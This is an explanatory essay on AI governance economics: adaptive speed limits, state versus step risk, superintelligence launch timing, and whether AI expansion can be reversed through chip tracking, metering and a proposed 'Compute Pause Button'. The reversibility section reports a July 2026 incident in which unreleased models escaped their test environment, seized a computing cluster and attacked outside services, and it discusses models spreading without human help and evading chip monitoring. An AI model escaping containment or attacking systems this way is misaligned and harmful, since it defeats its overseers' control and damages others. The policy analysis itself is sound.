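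For Fisher and Hanemann, whether we have to develop a resource to learn its value is therefore a question of fact. An oil company can't know whether a field is profitable until it drills, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. Biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental uncertainty could likewise be reduced without development, which favours waiting.

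Both sorts occur with AI. Before releasing a model, researchers can test whether it can write a computer virus, but they can't observe in a laboratory how millions of people will come to depend on it. The Project Syndicate commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends more small experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. That makes sense for harms that appear at small scale, but less for those that appear only once a system is in use almost everywhere.

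In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) design a rule for such experiments. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a trial with a limited group of users, and then approves or withdraws the system based on the results. They prefer this to making developers pay for the harm their systems cause, because a developer who wrongly believes a system is safe expects to pay little and releases it anyway. They see Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary example of such a trial.

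Their argument for trials depends on the regulator being able to withdraw the system. In the version of their model where it can't, the trial has no informational value because nobody can use the results. A developer can't recall a model's full internal parameters after publishing them for anyone to download, so the trial has to come before publication.

### A ceiling that rises with knowledge

The developer usually knows more than the regulator about how a system works, so a rule must not rely on the developer's honesty. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer knows.

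In the model, a firm can raise the level of a technology over time but can never lower it. The technology is either good or bad for society. Both the firm and the regulator learn more about which it is as the level rises and as time passes, and the firm learns at least as much as the regulator. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it may get a disproportionate share of the gains or bear too little of the harm. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies, fixed caps or any combination of these.

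Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee comes from what they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It sets that level as a ceiling for each date and revises the ceiling when it learns more. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays below the ceiling, and it cannot pay to exceed it.

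The proof has two parts. If the firm has no extra information, the regulator can't do better than its own best plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan achieves. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the ceiling. A firm that likes risk more than society does would hold back only if it had seen bad news or saw value in waiting for news, and in either case society gains from its caution.

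An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), explains why the firm shouldn't pay a tax below the ceiling. It found that a firm responds most strongly to what it discovers when its research is untaxed up to a hard quota. Under rules without the same guarantee, a firm can become slightly more optimistic at each step and continue until the expected damage to society is enormous.

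The adaptive ceiling has a political advantage too. If the technology has a finite number of levels, then of all the rules that offer the best guarantee, it is the only one the regulator never has a reason to replace halfway. Firms sometimes hurry or stall because they expect the rules to change, but they would gain nothing from doing so under this rule.

The theorem does not require a steady pace, despite the name "speed limit". In the two-period example where the regulator learns about the harm just by waiting, the best ceiling is zero in the first period. In the second period, the regulator removes the ceiling or, if the news is bad, keeps it at zero forever. If the regulator can learn only from expansion, the best ceiling allows full expansion at once. A fixed limit, such as 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, follows from the theorem only if it is the regulator's own best plan.

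The guarantee is also only as good as the regulator's knowledge. A regulator that learns nothing sets the same ceiling it would have set in ignorance, and the guarantee is weak if that plan was poor. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can measure the technology's level and enforce the ceiling, and they leave open who should set it and where. They also consider one firm at a time. A company in a race may expand up to the ceiling despite private bad news, and then society gets the guarantee but no benefit from what the company knows.

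### Rate limit, small trial or no limit

A rate limit makes sense if the expansion is hard to undo, the possible harm is much larger than the benefit, and people will learn something useful in the time gained. There must also be a reason to grow slowly instead of pausing and then expanding all at once. One reason is that some uses are safer than others and can go first. Another is that people can learn about the next level of growth from the current one, but only with time. The second reason would support a rate limit on AI compute if problems with a new generation of models took, say, a year to appear and developers could otherwise finish two more generations by then.

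A small trial makes sense only if real use reveals harms that laboratory tests miss, those harms appear at small scale, and the trial can be contained. If the trial is likely to miss the harm, a clean result may be worse than no trial, because officials may take it as proof of safety.

Option value gives no reason to limit an expansion if people can quickly undo it and would notice the harm before it became serious, or if the possible harm is small. Delay is also pointless if nobody will learn anything, either by waiting or by expanding. The planner should then expand if the average outcome is good and otherwise never expand.

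These models fit AI imperfectly because they treat the technology as a single thing that is either harmful or not, so years of safe use count as evidence that it will stay safe. But an AI system trained with ten times the compute may have abilities that earlier systems lacked, and their safe record is weak evidence of how safe those abilities are. Koh and Sanguanmoo come closest to handling this, since the regulator in their model may learn very little about high levels from low ones. The more each generation differs from the last, the less a planner learns by waiting at the current level, unless researchers use the time to study what the next generation could do.

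## Whether slower growth lowers total risk, and what delay costs

A limit on AI growth gives researchers more time before stronger systems appear. It also prolongs the use of existing systems, which may themselves be dangerous. Slower growth therefore lowers total risk only if AI safety improves enough in the added time to offset the longer exposure to existing systems.

### State risk and step risk

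The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up with the time the world spends at a given level of capability. For example, every month that a model is in use, someone may use it to make a weapon, or it may escape its developer's control. Step risk, which some authors call transition risk, comes from each advance to a higher level, such as training a model whose abilities nobody yet knows.

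Suppose AI passes through three generations of models, and each generation adds a step risk of 5% and a state risk of 1% a month. If each generation lasts six months, the state risks add up to 18% and the step risks to 15%, for a total of 33%. If a government halves the speed, each generation lasts a year, so the state risks add up to 36% while the step risks stay at 15%, for a total of 51%. The slowdown makes the world safer only if people use the extra time to cut the combined risk by more than 35%.

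Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts both risks and the effect of safety research into one equation:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

- λ is the hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. The catastrophe here is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.
- F is the capability of the best model, and F′ is how fast it rises per month.
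- h(F) is the state risk per month of operating a model with capability F.
- k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by F′ gives the step risk per month.
- S is safety knowledge, the accumulated results of safety research. Whenever S rises by 0.69, both risks halve.

Safety knowledge is a stock, so a month of research lowers the danger of every later model as well as the current one. Without any such knowledge, the hazards over a whole period add up to

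H = sum of (h × months spent at each level) + sum of (k × capability gained)

Halving the speed doubles the first sum and leaves the second unchanged. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is slightly lower than H when H is small. In the example above, a total of 33% corresponds to a probability of 28%, and a total of 51% corresponds to 40%.

Gan also simulates limits in a case where safety research achieves nothing. At full speed, the simulated period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a rule leaves only 7.7% of a lab's compute for capability research, the period lasts a year longer and the probability rises by 5.4 percentage points. If the lab may use only older models for research, a similar delay adds 16.8 percentage points, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

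A complete pause can have the opposite effect. If the lab keeps receiving chips during the pause, it later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. In the simulation, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, but a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises it. This result assumes that step risk depends only on how far capability advances. If hurried advances are more dangerous, for example because developers skip tests, the rush after the pause could cancel the benefit.

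### How much safety research a risk ceiling requires

Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise both safety and speed. The safety promise is a ceiling on the monthly hazard, a policy the AI Futures Project has proposed. The speed promise is that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so the lab has 30 months in all.

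The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. Without safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the industry ceiling. At that rate, a catastrophe would occur after 11 days on average. Lowering the hazard to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings. If the lab devotes all its compute to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures).

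This fits into 30 months, but the lab must also use some compute to build the final model. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months of only safety research would not be enough, and no rule could fulfill both promises.

Gan proposes a policy that comes close to this minimum. For the first year, the lab devotes all its compute to safety research and doesn't improve its models. It then develops them as it would have at full speed, but one year later. Because its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, it can do this with one eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest can go to safety research or to customers.

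| Policy | Productivity of safety research (assumed value = 1) | Probability of catastrophe | AI services lost over two years | AI services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | – | – |
| One year of safety research, then development with all spare compute on safety | 0.69 | 8% | 100% | 13% |
| The same policy | 1 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| One year of safety research, then development with 5% of compute on safety | 1 | 9%, but exceeds the ceiling | 51% | 4.7% |
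| 7.5 months of safety research, then development with 40% of compute on safety | 1 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

The second row shows the main result. At 0.69 times the assumed productivity, the policy barely stays below the ceiling, and the probability of catastrophe is 8%. The lab serves no customers for the 30 months until development is complete. Services then return to normal, so the loss to customers looks moderate over five years.

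All these numbers are inputs to a scenario or follow from them, and Gan states that they are not estimates. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to check the algebra and write the simulation code. The AI Futures Project gave the figures of 18 months and 75% "for the sake of example". Surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5% to 10%.

The assumed productivity of safety research matters most, and it also comes from an illustration. The AI Futures Project supposed that careful regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan attributes this whole reduction to a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to achieve it. The model therefore assumes that a year of safety research reduces the risk this much. Its results show how much safety progress the two promises require, but they aren't evidence that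 a year of research would achieve it.

The policy of learning first also depends on early research remaining useful. If half of that research's value disappears as models become more capable, the policy works only if research is 7% more productive than the scenario assumes. At the assumed productivity, the ceiling fails even though the lab has followed the policy.

A low monthly hazard also does not guarantee a low total risk. In Gan's simulation, if safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, a lab that slows down whenever it reaches the hazard ceiling finishes more than four years late. This raises the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because the lab spends so many months at a hazard just below the ceiling.

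### The danger of standing still

Stopping progress forever is safe only if the present is safe. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, for example from nuclear war, it has a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of surviving for five thousand.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this point against economic models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that once a dangerous technology exists, progress can lower risk by bringing technical solutions sooner. Progress also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Risk may then rise with wealth at first and later fall. In an earlier version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), they call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist who proposed a similar curve for inequality.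 In that case, faster growth would get humanity through the period of highest risk sooner.

A simple formula shows what this implies for the safest speed. If capability grows at speed v, each unit of progress takes 1/v months, so it adds a state risk of h/v. If step risk depends only on the distance covered, it adds the same amount at any speed, and faster is always safer. If the step risk of each unit instead rises in proportion to the speed, the total per unit is

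h/v + c × v

where c measures how much more dangerous hurried progress is. This total is lowest at v = √(h/c). The safest speed is therefore above zero whenever there is any state risk, but it is not unlimited. If state risk falls to a quarter, the safest speed halves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same conclusion for growth in general, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes.

Their result concerns all technology speeding up together, so it doesn't refute limits on AI. A limit on AI compute slows AI but not vaccine research or the work of human safety researchers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses such selective slowing, known as differential technological development, and suggests that several years of it could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

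Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper differs from Gan's mainly on where protection comes from. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, it comes from technical progress and wealth, which a general slowdown would delay. In Gan's, it comes from safety research, which can continue while AI capability is held constant. It is an open question how well safety research works without stronger models to study, and the answer affects the case for slowing down more than any of the formulas do.

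### When to launch a superintelligent system

Two further papers address when people should launch an AI system far more capable than themselves. In both, waiting makes the launch safer but leaves people exposed to other dangers.

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers the survival of humanity. Suppose the launch would cause extinction with probability r, which falls by a proportion s each year as safety improves. Until the launch, humanity also faces a background extinction risk of b per year, which a successful launch would end. The chance of surviving both until and through a launch at time T is

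e^(−bT) × (1 − r)

Waiting another year improves this chance as long as the probability of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage than b. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

r = b / (b + s)

In Binder's example, b is 0.1% and s is 10%, so humanity should launch when the risk is about 1%. If the risk started at 50%, it would take almost 40 years to fall to that level.

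A government that cares mainly about its own survival would launch sooner. If it believes a rival has a 1% chance of destroying it each year, then by the same formula, it would launch at a risk of 9%. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique can increase the danger to humanity if it makes a launch just safe enough for such a government to go ahead.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead considers only the people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeded, it could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises their life expectancy as long as

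(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years of life, the cut-off is 33%.

If safety improves over time, it can be better to wait. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that if the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years when the risk starts at 50%, 8 months when it starts at 20%, and none when it starts at 5%. Very slow progress in safety can also favour an immediate launch, because waiting then reduces the risk only slightly.

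Binder's formula explains most of the gap between 9.4 years and almost 40. In Bostrom's model, the danger of waiting is that people die of ordinary causes, at a rate of one in 40, or 2.5%, a year. Using 2.5% in the formula instead of 0.1% raises the level of risk at which to launch from 1% to 20%. Bostrom and Binder can agree completely about AI and still recommend dates decades apart, because Bostrom counts individual deaths while Binder counts only extinction.

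The model's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a population of 8.2 billion. That is less than a third of the model's rate. The error shrinks for delays of several decades, because the people alive today will grow old and become more likely to die in any given year.

Considering only existing people is also controversial. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent. Bostrom replied to critics in the paper's online discussion that, all things considered, he would not endorse considering only existing people. The paper notes that very long delays could be best if future generations count.

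People also disagree about when to pause. Bostrom often favours reaching the new capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deployment. He expects safety to improve fastest during that pause, because researchers could test the actual system and use it to help with safety work.

Gan finds the start of the period better under most assumptions. In that model, the value of pausing for a month is

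safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − state hazard of the current model

At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It turns negative after 15.9 of the 18 months, because by then the current model is very dangerous and little additional danger is still to come. Starting the pause later is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. In that case the best time to start is month 9.2, which leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

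These answers rest on different assumptions about a finished but unreleased system. In Bostrom's basic model, the system adds no danger during the pause, although he also considers a rise in death rates over that period. In Gan's model, it remains dangerous throughout. A late pause is therefore attractive only if developers can contain the system while they study it.

### What a year's delay costs

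If superintelligence could end disease and ageing, about 62 million people would die for each year it was delayed. This is an upper limit, because AI would not prevent every death and existing AI tools would keep contributing to medicine under most limits.

Delay also keeps people poor for longer. If AI raised world economic growth from 3% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave the economy about 6% smaller at each later date, until growth levelled off. People in poverty would lose the most, because a little extra income matters more to them.

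Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much existential risk such growth could justify. His planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but may cause extinction in any year. For illustration, suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction each year, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should maximise

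e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

where T is the number of years of use. The best choice is 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but has a 33% chance of killing them all. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4.4%. The answer depends mostly on how much rich people gain from becoming even richer.

Longer lives are a stronger reason than higher consumption to accept risk, because the value of extra years of life falls more slowly than the value of extra purchases. According to Bostrom, Jones finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

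Neither result settles whether to pause, since a pause might make the later use of AI safer. Houlden (2024) added this possibility in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code for the optimal pauses. In the corrected version, a pause is optimal in some cases.

To find the break-even point for a year's delay, suppose that a successful launch would end ordinary deaths and a failed one would kill everyone. If the risk of launching now is P, delay costs 62 million lives with probability 1 − P, because a failed launch would not have saved anyone. If the delay lowers the risk by Δ, it saves Δ × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

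Δ = (1 − P) × 0.76%

If future generations count, extinction becomes a much greater loss, while the loss from a year's ordinary deaths stays about the same. But waiting then has another important drawback, because any background extinction risk also threatens everyone who might live later. The table assumes 100 future people for each person alive today. It uses two background risks, Binder's 0.1% a year and the 0.0001% for natural disasters in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022).

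| Risk of launching now | Break-even for existing people | As a share of the risk | Break-even with future people, background risk 0.1% a year | Break-even with future people, background risk 0.0001% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% | 0.11 points | 0.007 points |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% | 0.10 points | 0.007 points |
| 20% | 0.61 points | 3% | 0.09 points | 0.006 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% | 0.05 points | 0.004 points |

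If the risk from AI is 20%, a year's delay benefits existing people if it lowers that risk to 19.4% or less. If the risk is 1%, the delay would have to remove three quarters of it, which is a lot to expect from one year. People who think AI is fairly safe therefore have good reason to oppose delay if they count only those alive today. If they also count future generations, removing about a tenth of the 1% risk is enough to justify the delay, even with the higher background risk.

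Higher living standards alone give a similar result. Suppose AI has no effect on death rates but doubles the value of each year of life, and people have 40 years left. If the launch risk is 20%, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers that risk by 0.8 percentage points. If AI made life ten times better, the break-even reduction would still be only 1.8 points, because a year's delay postpones the improvement by one fortieth of a remaining lifetime.

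The average for existing people hides a conflict between age groups. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year. If the launch risk is 20%, lowering it by less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to make waiting a year in her interest. An 80-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying in the next year, so for him the risk would have to fall by about 4 percentage points. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch.

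Existing AI may also make waiting more dangerous than either background risk in the table implies. In Gan's scenario, the first model has a state hazard equivalent to about 2.8% a year, before safety research lowers it. If this is the background risk and the launch risk is 20%, the break-even is above 2 points, even if future generations count. Without safety research, the state hazard at the end of the period is 2.82 a month, so even a week's wait would be extremely dangerous. A developer that still controlled every copy of the current model could reduce this danger by withdrawing it during the pause.

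## Which parts of AI expansion can be undone

Undoing an AI expansion can mean halting it, going back to the chips or models that existed before it, or repairing its effects, for example by restoring computers that an AI system has damaged. The owner of a new data centre can switch it off within hours and sell the chips within months. But if the owner has already trained a model there and copied it to other sites, those copies remain, along with any harm the model has done.

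A reversibility requirement is much easier to meet if it covers only a reliable way to halt than if it also covers repair. The table shows how far halting and repair are possible for the main parts of an AI expansion. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

| | Can people halt it? | Can they wind it back? | Can they repair its effects? |
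|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, while a few factories make nearly all of them | Mostly, if officials know where the chips are | Scrapping a chip leaves the models trained on it |
| Data centres | Yes, but the owner loses money on unfinished sites | Yes, within months | As for chips |
| Weights that the developer keeps | Yes, the developer can stop running the model | The developer can delete them, but can't prove that no copy remains | Partly |
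| Published weights | No | No | Only through defences, such as more secure software |
| Published methods | Governments can restrict further research | No | Partly, by lowering limits on compute |
| Society's dependence on AI | Yes, by limiting new uses | Slowly, if the old skills and systems survive | Yes, at a cost that grows with time |

Governments could halt the supply of new chips at the factories. Chips already sold are harder to withdraw, as Barnett explains in *The Closing Window* (2026). Most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but smuggled chips leave no sales records, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Even a small gap in the records could matter. If a registry had missed 1% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, the missing chips could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's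 in about five weeks at full speed, provided their owners could link them.

Dependence on AI builds up without anyone choosing it. A hospital that replaces its schedulers with an AI system can easily go back after a month. After five years, going back is harder because the schedulers have other jobs and nobody maintains the old software. Barnett expects the visible drawbacks of restraining AI to grow as the economy, the armed forces and people's private lives come to rely on it.

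### Fifteen ways to lose the ability to stop

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks how governments that see no need to restrain AI today could lose the ability to do so later. He starts from a plan in which states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes the prohibition easier to evade, and let other states check that they comply. People could keep using existing models.

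He then identifies 15 developments that would break some part of this plan. He judges how reversible each one is and which of the others it would cause or make worse.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need far less training compute or gain ability by working longer on a problem; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can survive and spread without human help |
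| Difficult to reverse (6) | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible (4) | Tampering with chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to allow inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

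These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and his institute, MIRI, has a firm position. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier research concludes that every path is unacceptably dangerous except one in which humanity builds an "off switch" for AI development and then probably uses it.

Barnett also rates each development separately, although one can lead to another. By his account, eight of the other 14 developments can directly cause someone to develop a dangerous model. He rates two of these eight, tampering with chip monitoring and refusing inspections, as reversible. Officials may be able to repair a monitoring system within two months, but the repair comes too late if somebody finishes training a dangerous model in the meantime.

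### Why better methods and dangerous models are so hard to undo

Once people have learned a more efficient training method, nobody can make them unlearn it. Estimates of how fast such methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to 60-fold a year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, an equally capable model would take 10 chips after about six years at the low estimate and 20 months at the high one. Governments can respond by monitoring ever smaller groups of chips. But if a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough, Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

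He uses the term "catastrophically dangerous" for models that could themselves do enormous harm, models that could substantially help to develop such a system, for example by automating AI research, and models that somebody could modify to do either. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments need to watch only the largest data centres before anyone trains such a model. Afterwards, they also have to watch small groups of chips, which are much more numerous and easier to hide.

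Deleting a model doesn't restore the earlier situation, because the developer can't prove that every copy is gone. During ordinary training, a developer puts many copies on different chips and regularly saves intermediate versions. The weights of the leading openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Even a tamper-proof log might not record a theft, because a thief may be able to reconstruct the weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer could keep a secret copy more easily than any outsider, and surveillance that starts after training may start too late. Inspectors who find no copy in one building still can't rule out one elsewhere.

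Proving that a model has been deleted matters most between rivals who fear being cheated. A company that withdraws a faulty medical chatbot doesn't have to prove that it kept no copy, because patients are safe once the company stops running it. Being unable to prove deletion makes a model impossible to undo only if a single hidden copy would be dangerous.

### What a reversibility requirement could demand

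Regulations could require an operator to write a shutdown plan and test how long it takes. The relevant time includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the shutdown. If a company takes two days to notice and another day to decide, it gains little by cutting the power in one minute instead of an hour.

The test should also allow for a system that isn't where the operator expects it. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their closed test environment together, took over a computing cluster at the company and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A plan that covered only the test environment would have failed. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as evidence that companies already struggle to control new models.

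Under staged deployment, a developer would widen access only while it could still withdraw the model. Employees might use it first, then a few customers, then the public, all through the developer's own servers. Sharing the weights, even with a small group of partners, would give up much of the developer's control. The authorities might be able to stop further copying, but Barnett notes that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had already passed the weights on.

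Chips could also be designed to stop unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute describes this kind of metering in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. The authority, which could be the chipmaker or several governments acting together, licenses a limited amount of training or use. When the user has used up this allowance, the work stops until the authority grants another. If the allowances are small, the authority can switch off a model by not renewing them.

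The size of a chip's allowance determines how soon the chip stops after its last renewal. If the allowance covers one week of work at full speed, the chip stops after one week at full speed or two weeks at half speed. An operator that had saved unused allowances could continue even longer. Allowances that expire on a fixed date would prevent this.

Aguirre thinks today's chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version, and he points to existing products with similar functions. Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely, and Intel sells processors with features that it unlocks later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate that a version based on firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year. But a well-funded operator might tamper with it or forge the permissions. More secure hardware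 would take several years to develop. An early version would therefore restrain companies that mostly obey the law, but probably not a government determined to evade it.

Officials can reduce the supply of chips only if they know where the chips are, so a reversibility requirement could include tracking them from the factory. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that makers register each chip and record every later transfer. A chip's location can be checked by timing its reply to a message. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed reply within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres from the station that sent the message. Barnett would also discourage sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could instead rent computing power from large, easily tracked data centres.

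Services that depend on AI would need a fallback, such as staff who can do the work by hand or an older system that still runs. A hospital could test its fallback by switching off its AI scheduler for a day. Under Barnett's plan, people could keep using existing models, so most services would never need the fallback. But if states stop trusting the devices that monitor chips, he thinks they may have to power down whole data centres and let foreign inspectors check that the chips are off.

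### A data centre and a model release

Suppose a company wants to build a $3 billion data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, and a regulator requires it to be able to halt the expansion within a day. Metering with daily permissions would allow this if nobody tampers with the chips. If the building and chips lose their value evenly over five years, each idle day costs about $1.6 million. The company could state this cost in advance and insure against it or set money aside. To reverse more of the expansion, it could sell the chips to another registered owner, but this would not reduce the world's installed compute.

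At full speed, the site's chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. If the resulting model is dangerous, switching off the site no longer solves the problem. If the company instead uses the site to run existing models for customers, shutting it down leaves no new model behind, but those customers need a fallback. A regulator could therefore approve the building and require separate permission for any large training run there.

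Suppose a developer releases a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can withdraw access within hours. But it can't undo attacks that customers have already carried out with the model's help, and rivals may have trained their own models on its answers. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, cites an industry estimate that preventing such training could add about seven months to the American lead over China.

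Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't halt the release. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so copies could spread around the world before anyone noticed a problem. A strict regulator would have to forbid publication unless a permanent release would be acceptable.

Even successfully withdrawing a model may gain only limited time. Chinese models and models with published weights have lagged the best American ones by about eight months. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year. It recommended using the remaining four months to fix vulnerable software, which would reduce the harm from every such model, including those that nobody can withdraw.

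### Whether the requirement amounts to a ban

The main objection to a strict reversibility requirement is that knowledge cannot be unlearned. Developers learn something from every large training run about how to train the next model. A rule that allowed only fully reversible expansions would therefore prohibit all such runs, along with most university research on AI.

A strict requirement would also share the drawbacks of the precautionary principle. According to *Radical Optionality*, overly restrictive rules may push AI development into countries with less oversight and delay its benefits. A more basic problem is that a principle based on uncertainty about the risks gives little guidance on what to regulate.

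A weaker requirement avoids most of these problems by allowing irreversible steps as long as governments can still halt later ones. For Barnett, this means that major governments could still restrict further development sufficiently if they came to see it as unacceptably risky. For example, if researchers found a method that halves the compute needed to train a model, the weaker requirement would let them publish it, which a strict rule would forbid, provided that officials could monitor clusters half as large as before. *Radical Optionality* similarly recommends that governments prepare to regulate instead of deciding now whether to do so.

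The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports building the capacity to stop but warns that many international versions of it would concentrate power, and that restraint could unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments. Poorly designed limits could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

The weaker requirement can still turn into a ban if the tools for checking compliance are too crude, because governments may have to shut down whole data centres to stop one dangerous activity. The Institute for Progress warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

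The other way to lose the capacity to stop is through the models themselves. A model that can automate AI research might destroy that capacity as soon as somebody trains it, because its owner could use it to find better methods on a small number of chips. Preserving the capacity then means not training such a model. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so a cautious government would also have to refuse some runs that would have been harmless. The weaker requirement therefore becomes more restrictive as the next model gets closer to being able to automate AI research.

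Barnett recommends acting early because governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. That is a good argument for preparations that take little money or effort, but a weaker one for stopping development, because the same uncertainty existed with every earlier generation of models and would have justified stopping at any of them.

### Three proposals for keeping the capacity to stop

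As preparation, Barnett recommends tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing devices that monitor chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks with China. None of these steps would halt AI development, and he expects them to cost relatively little today.

Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and propose a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that could stop any training run above a set amount of compute. An international body would set the limit, chips would shut down to enforce it, and inspectors would check the records. The proposal includes metering, a chip registry, identity checks for large cloud customers and national quotas for chip production. It also includes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training so that nobody can use them outside approved hardware without a key from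 an oversight body. This would make theft or unauthorised publication harder, but the developer could still misuse the model internally.

The proposed system doesn't exist yet, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on political will, technical progress and international cooperation. They took most of the mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI, so their agreement with Barnett is not independent support for his recommendations.

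The Institute for Progress starts from more doubt about whether AI development will need slowing at all. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist and colleagues write that they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They therefore propose only measures that meet five criteria:

- They target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
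- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
- They don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The 23 recommendations include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and starting new research on how to verify what chips are doing. Others would strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. If automated AI research later crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and compute from the riskiest work to safety research or products for customers.

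By these criteria, some parts of the Compute Pause Button are much easier to defend than others. A chip registry costs little and helps catch smugglers even if AI never becomes catastrophic, and the Institute for Progress recommends an American one. Production quotas would restrict every user of AI chips, including those who do nothing dangerous. Somebody might misuse an authority that can switch off chips around the world.

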